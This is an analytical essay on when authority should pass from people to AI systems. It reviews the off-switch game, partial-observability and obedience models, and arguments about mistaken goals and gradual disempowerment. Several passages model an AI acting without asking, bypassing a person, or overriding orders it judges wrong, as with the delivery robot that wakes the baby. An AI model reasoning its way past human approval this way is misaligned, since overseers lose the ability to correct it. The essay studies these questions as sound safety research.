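The usual reason for giving people authority over AI systems is that people know more about the context. At the invented bank, the investigators are slow, but they understand the law and the customer's circumstances. Suppose the bank buys a program that also takes both into account, makes mistakes as rarely as the team and answers in two minutes. When the bank must decide whether to stop every payment through one large service, the program's expected cost is $30,000 and the team's is $920,000. Breadth of information and speed of response both favour the program, so a bank that still wants people to decide needs another reason.

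### When local knowledge can travel

Hayek argued for leaving decisions to the person on the spot because a central planner could not obtain local knowledge in time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case. Machine learning can turn a shopkeeper's feel for local customers into data that head office can copy, and an AI model can process far more of that data at once than an executive can.

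The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, so ownership determines what each party could still earn if they stopped working together. A manager who owns her café would still get some of the benefit of knowing local tastes, so she puts more effort into learning them. If she can't pass this knowledge on, headquarters gains nothing from owning the café without her, so she should own it.

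If AI lets headquarters acquire the knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

- λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort. At λ = 1, coordination adds nothing.
- α is the value of a manager's extra effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. Central ownership can also be better with a smaller increase, for instance when headquarters' own effort matters most.

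With N cafés, of which headquarters can process information about only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 50 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 6 for central control to be better if headquarters can keep track of 10 cafés, but only 1.2 if it can keep track of all 50. AI therefore favours the centre both by making local knowledge transferable and by raising K.

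The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples include Mrs. Fields Cookies, where in the 1980s a computer system told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

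Most of this evidence concerns older information technology, and concentration measures how much large firms sell, not who makes decisions inside them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not continue as AI improves, and that some decisions will still be better made locally because of distance. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait for a signal to reach Earth and return.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their paper, Goldfarb argues that AI could also have the opposite effect. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to run a supply chain, while the manual already covers many local decisions. A café owner whose AI system could forecast demand and manage stock might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation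 task. He also points to online shops that use Shopify's tools but make their own business decisions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outward, but they expect coordination to favour the centre when the parts depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb's case depends on many people having access to good AI systems at competitive prices. He warns that wide access would also help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

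### AI as worker, expert or adviser

Even if an organisation becomes more centralised, people may keep some kinds of decision and lose others. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study firms in which workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert. An expert can support

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers, where z is the share of problems that a worker can solve alone and h is the share of the expert's working time that each question takes. If h is 0.1, an expert can support 25 workers who solve 60% of their problems, or 50 who solve 80%.

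Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which can either do the work themselves or only give advice.

| Kind of AI | What changes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, with a routine worker's knowledge | The best experts support AI agents, and some human workers become experts | The most knowledgeable people, while the least knowledgeable may lose |
| Works alone, with an expert's knowledge | Some human experts return to routine work, and the least knowledgeable workers take their problems to AI | Both the most and the least knowledgeable people |
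| Gives advice only | Workers ask AI for help if it knows enough to be useful | Mainly the least knowledgeable people |

In the second row, AI can take the higher layer's place. A worker who meets an unfamiliar problem brings it to the AI system and follows its answer, so the system has real authority even if the worker's manager has formal authority.

Total output is higher when AI agents can work alone, because a rule that limits them to advice leaves some computing power idle. A government that imposed such a rule would trade some output for a larger benefit to the least knowledgeable workers. However, the model assumes that everyone can observe how much an AI agent knows and that its answers are correct whenever it knows enough, so it does not cover agents that confidently give wrong answers.

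### The off-switch game with a cost of waiting

Economic models explain when an organisation would give authority to AI. Other work considers when an AI system would have reason to leave a decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot tries to do what is good for the person but, unlike the person, is unsure what that is.

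Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the robot waits, the person permits the action only when it is good, which is worth 7. The robot should therefore accept a delay that costs up to 6. In general, when the chance of harm is p,

value of asking = the smaller of (1 − p) × 10 and p × 20

Asking lets the robot avoid the harm it could cause by acting when action looks worthwhile on average, and recover the benefit it would lose by switching itself off when action doesn't.

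The original game has no cost of waiting. The last column of this table adds one of 0.5 a minute.

| Chance of harm | Best result without asking | Result with asking, before delay | Value of asking | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 48 seconds |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 2.4 seconds |

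As the robot learns to recognise harmful actions, it has less reason to wait. At a 2% chance of harm, waiting is worthwhile only if a person can notice the request, understand it and answer within 48 seconds. The robot acts alone here because the delay would hurt the person more than her answer would help her, not because it has a motive to escape control.

The size of the possible harm can change this result. If the bad outcome is worth −2,000 instead of −20, the robot should not act alone even at a 2% chance of harm. Asking is then worth 9.8, and the robot should wait up to about 20 minutes for an answer. Better knowledge therefore weakens the case for asking much sooner for routine actions than for potentially disastrous ones.

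#### People who make mistakes

These figures are for a person who never errs. If she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, asking her when the chance of harm is 2% gives 9.29, less than the 9.4 from acting alone, even if she answers instantly. With these payoffs, asking her helps only when the chance of harm is above about 2.6%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern, in which people err mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, they found that

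value of asking = σ²s − |µ|c

- µ is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ is the standard deviation of its belief.
- s measures how strongly the person's chance of permitting the action rises with its true value.
- c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess.

A robot that is nearly certain (small σ) gains little from a person's answer. If people also respond almost at random (s close to zero), asking can only do harm. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

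*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the calculation to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might hold.

### When the AI system can see what the person cannot

In the original game, the person has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side know something different in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system her computer runs. The AI system knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

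| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks and the question reveals nothing about the code, the person should refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the system runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code does little damage on the wrong computer. A well-meaning system therefore has reason to bypass a perfectly rational person.

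If the system could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would be 2. A short, accurate report can therefore preserve human authority without loss, as long as it takes little time and the person understands it.

Garber and colleagues proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make every decision alone without loss, so an AI system with strictly wider information would never need to ask the person. But "everything" includes what the person wants, and a system that knows more about shelves, software or fraud might still need to learn that from them. Garber and colleagues also found that when the person has more information, or the system has less, the best policy can be for the system to defer less.

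A person may also be able to supervise a system that knows more than she does if she treats its questions as warnings. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing. A fast grab for the top item is worth +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she expects the grab to be worth +49 and would allow it even if the robot asked.

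Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her mind, so the robot goes ahead and the stack probably falls. But if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the job when it asks. Averaged over sound and unsound jobs, this arrangement yields a payoff 96 higher than never asking, even though the robot is only half sure that she has these priorities. It works only if the robot shares her goals and reports honestly.

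The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. Those rewards lead the agent to accept oversight, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game accepts it because it is unsure what people want.

### An AI system that is confident and wrong

A robot uses its own estimate of the risk to decide whether to ask before acting. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance of harm when the true chance is 30%. If the harm would otherwise occur, asking prevents a 20-point loss, but waiting for the answer always loses 1 point. The robot calculates that asking would lose 0.6 points on average, so it acts without asking, even though asking would actually gain 5 points on average.

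In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how such errors arise when a robot learns its owner's preferences from her orders. If the owner sometimes gives a bad order, a robot that works out her real preferences can serve her better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot gained more and obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only correct orders.

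That result requires the robot's model to include everything the owner cares about. Suppose a delivery robot considers travel time and battery use but not noise. Its owner tells it to take the long corridor because a baby is asleep near the short one. The long corridor takes more time and battery, so the robot treats the order as a mistake, takes the short corridor and wakes the baby. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

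Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether they fit its own model. If they often did not, the model was probably missing something, and the robot kept obeying. This improved results when the model lacked features and did no harm otherwise. The tests used simulated owners whose errors were random, so they don't show how well the check would work with people who make the same mistake repeatedly. The researchers advised designers to favour obedience for now and to aim in the long run for robots that judge which orders to follow.

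A related paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), found that if people make mistakes, a robot that learns from their choices will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about what they want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible.

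A bank or hospital can compare an AI system's risk estimates with its record. If the system rated 1,000 actions at a 2% risk of harm and 300 did harm, it should lose authority over such actions. Records are less useful for rare disasters. Even after 3,000 harmless actions, the bank or hospital could be only 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and only if future cases resemble past ones.

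### Other grounds for human authority

Some reasons for human authority would remain even if an AI system were faster, better informed and well calibrated.

#### Legitimacy and accountability

A minister may know less than her officials about every question she decides. She has the right to decide because voters can remove her government, and officials who overruled her would be taking a right nobody gave them. This argument is strong for choices about whose interests count or which risks a society should accept. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people may want a human judge to sentence defendants even if AI could do it well.

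The argument is weaker for technical decisions such as when to brake. An accountable body can also give a machine priority, as aviation regulators did with TCAS. Legitimacy then requires that people choose who decides and can change that choice, but they need not make each decision themselves.

Accountability is a similarly limited reason to require human approval of each decision, because the person who set an AI system's constraints can answer for the harm it causes.

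#### Mistaken goals

The off-switch models assume that the AI system is trying to do what is good for the person. If its training has given it a different goal, better information will only make it better at pursuing that goal. A hospital system that learned to maximise the number of patients discharged might predict recovery better than any doctor and still send people home too early.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system has a seriously mistaken goal. The damage would be 10,000 if nobody could correct the system and 500 if people could. Keeping the power to correct it leads to losses of 50, including the expense of trained staff and the effects of slower decisions. That power reduces the expected damage by 95, so it is worth keeping. If the chance of a mistaken goal were 0.1%, the reduction would be only 9.5, which is less than the losses of 50. People who disagree about human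 control may therefore disagree mainly about these probabilities and losses.

The system's own assurances can't settle this dispute, because a system with a mistaken goal might give the same ones. Outside evidence that its goals are sound would weaken the case for correction, but evidence of its skill alone would not.

#### Decisions that cannot be undone

Giving up authority is less risky when people can take it back. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI system would improve a set of decisions by 10 units a year, and a 10% chance that it would make them worse by 50 units a year. Handing over the decisions permanently is worth 4 units a year on average, or 40 over ten years. If people can try the system for a year and then keep it only if it works, the expected total is 85. Being able to reverse the decision is therefore worth 45 units, even though the system will probably do well.

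This assumes that a year is long enough to reveal a problem, and that reversal remains possible in practice. An organisation may have a legal right to resume control but no staff who still know how to do the work. Other firms may also have built their operations around the system's speed.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, who has called for a theory of hierarchical agency, and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control permanently without any AI system seizing power. They say that institutions serve people, and people can influence them, partly because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas.

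If AI systems do this work better or more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. As institutions need people less, people have less leverage over them. Losses in one area can spread to others, for example when firms that no longer rely on human workers use their wealth to influence laws. Each transfer of authority could pass the bank's cost comparison, yet together the transfers could leave people with little say. The Spanish power plants posed a similar problem, since each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

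States funded by oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because they depend less on taxes and may have less reason to listen to citizens. But Norway remained democratic after it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive such a change.

One objection is that people don't need to work to keep influence. Pensioners vote, shareholders appoint boards, and people could ask AI systems that faithfully served them to help protect their position. This objection is serious, but votes and shares give people formal authority, and real authority may pass to whoever prepares the options they choose from. Even if everyone gets good advice, a firm that keeps people in charge may still lose business to one that doesn't. People who own little would also have less protection than shareholders.

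Another objection is that the argument doesn't establish how likely the process is or how fast it would happen. Governments could respond along the way with taxes, competition law or rules that reserve some decisions for people. Goldfarb's account also gives a reason to expect a different outcome if AI makes many small firms and individuals more capable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share some of the concern, since they expect concentrated firms to gain political influence and AI systems to shape what voters read. But they think the danger depends less on centralisation than on whether those with power remain accountable.

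### What it costs to refuse

Keeping people in charge can also do harm. The F-16 pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona survived because his aircraft acted without his permission. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but adds that machines are sometimes wrong and that people should then reject their refusals.

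The harm from waiting is easy to overlook. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system could either start emergency treatment at once or wait for a doctor's approval. Among 1,000 patients a year, waiting leads to 10 deaths, while acting without approval leads to 3 deaths from wrong treatments. Each wrong treatment leaves a record, and the family may sue. Nobody can identify the 10 patients who would have lived with faster treatment, so the hospital may require approval even though more patients die that way.

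The hospital can use different rules for different patients. Suppose all 3 wrong treatments involve a single drug, which 100 of the patients need, and a doctor would catch every error. If waiting is equally dangerous for all patients, requiring approval only for that drug would lead to 1 death a year. Doctors could still review the other treatments afterwards and withdraw the system's permission if its results worsened. For withdrawal to remain practical, the hospital would need enough doctors who still practise emergency treatment themselves.
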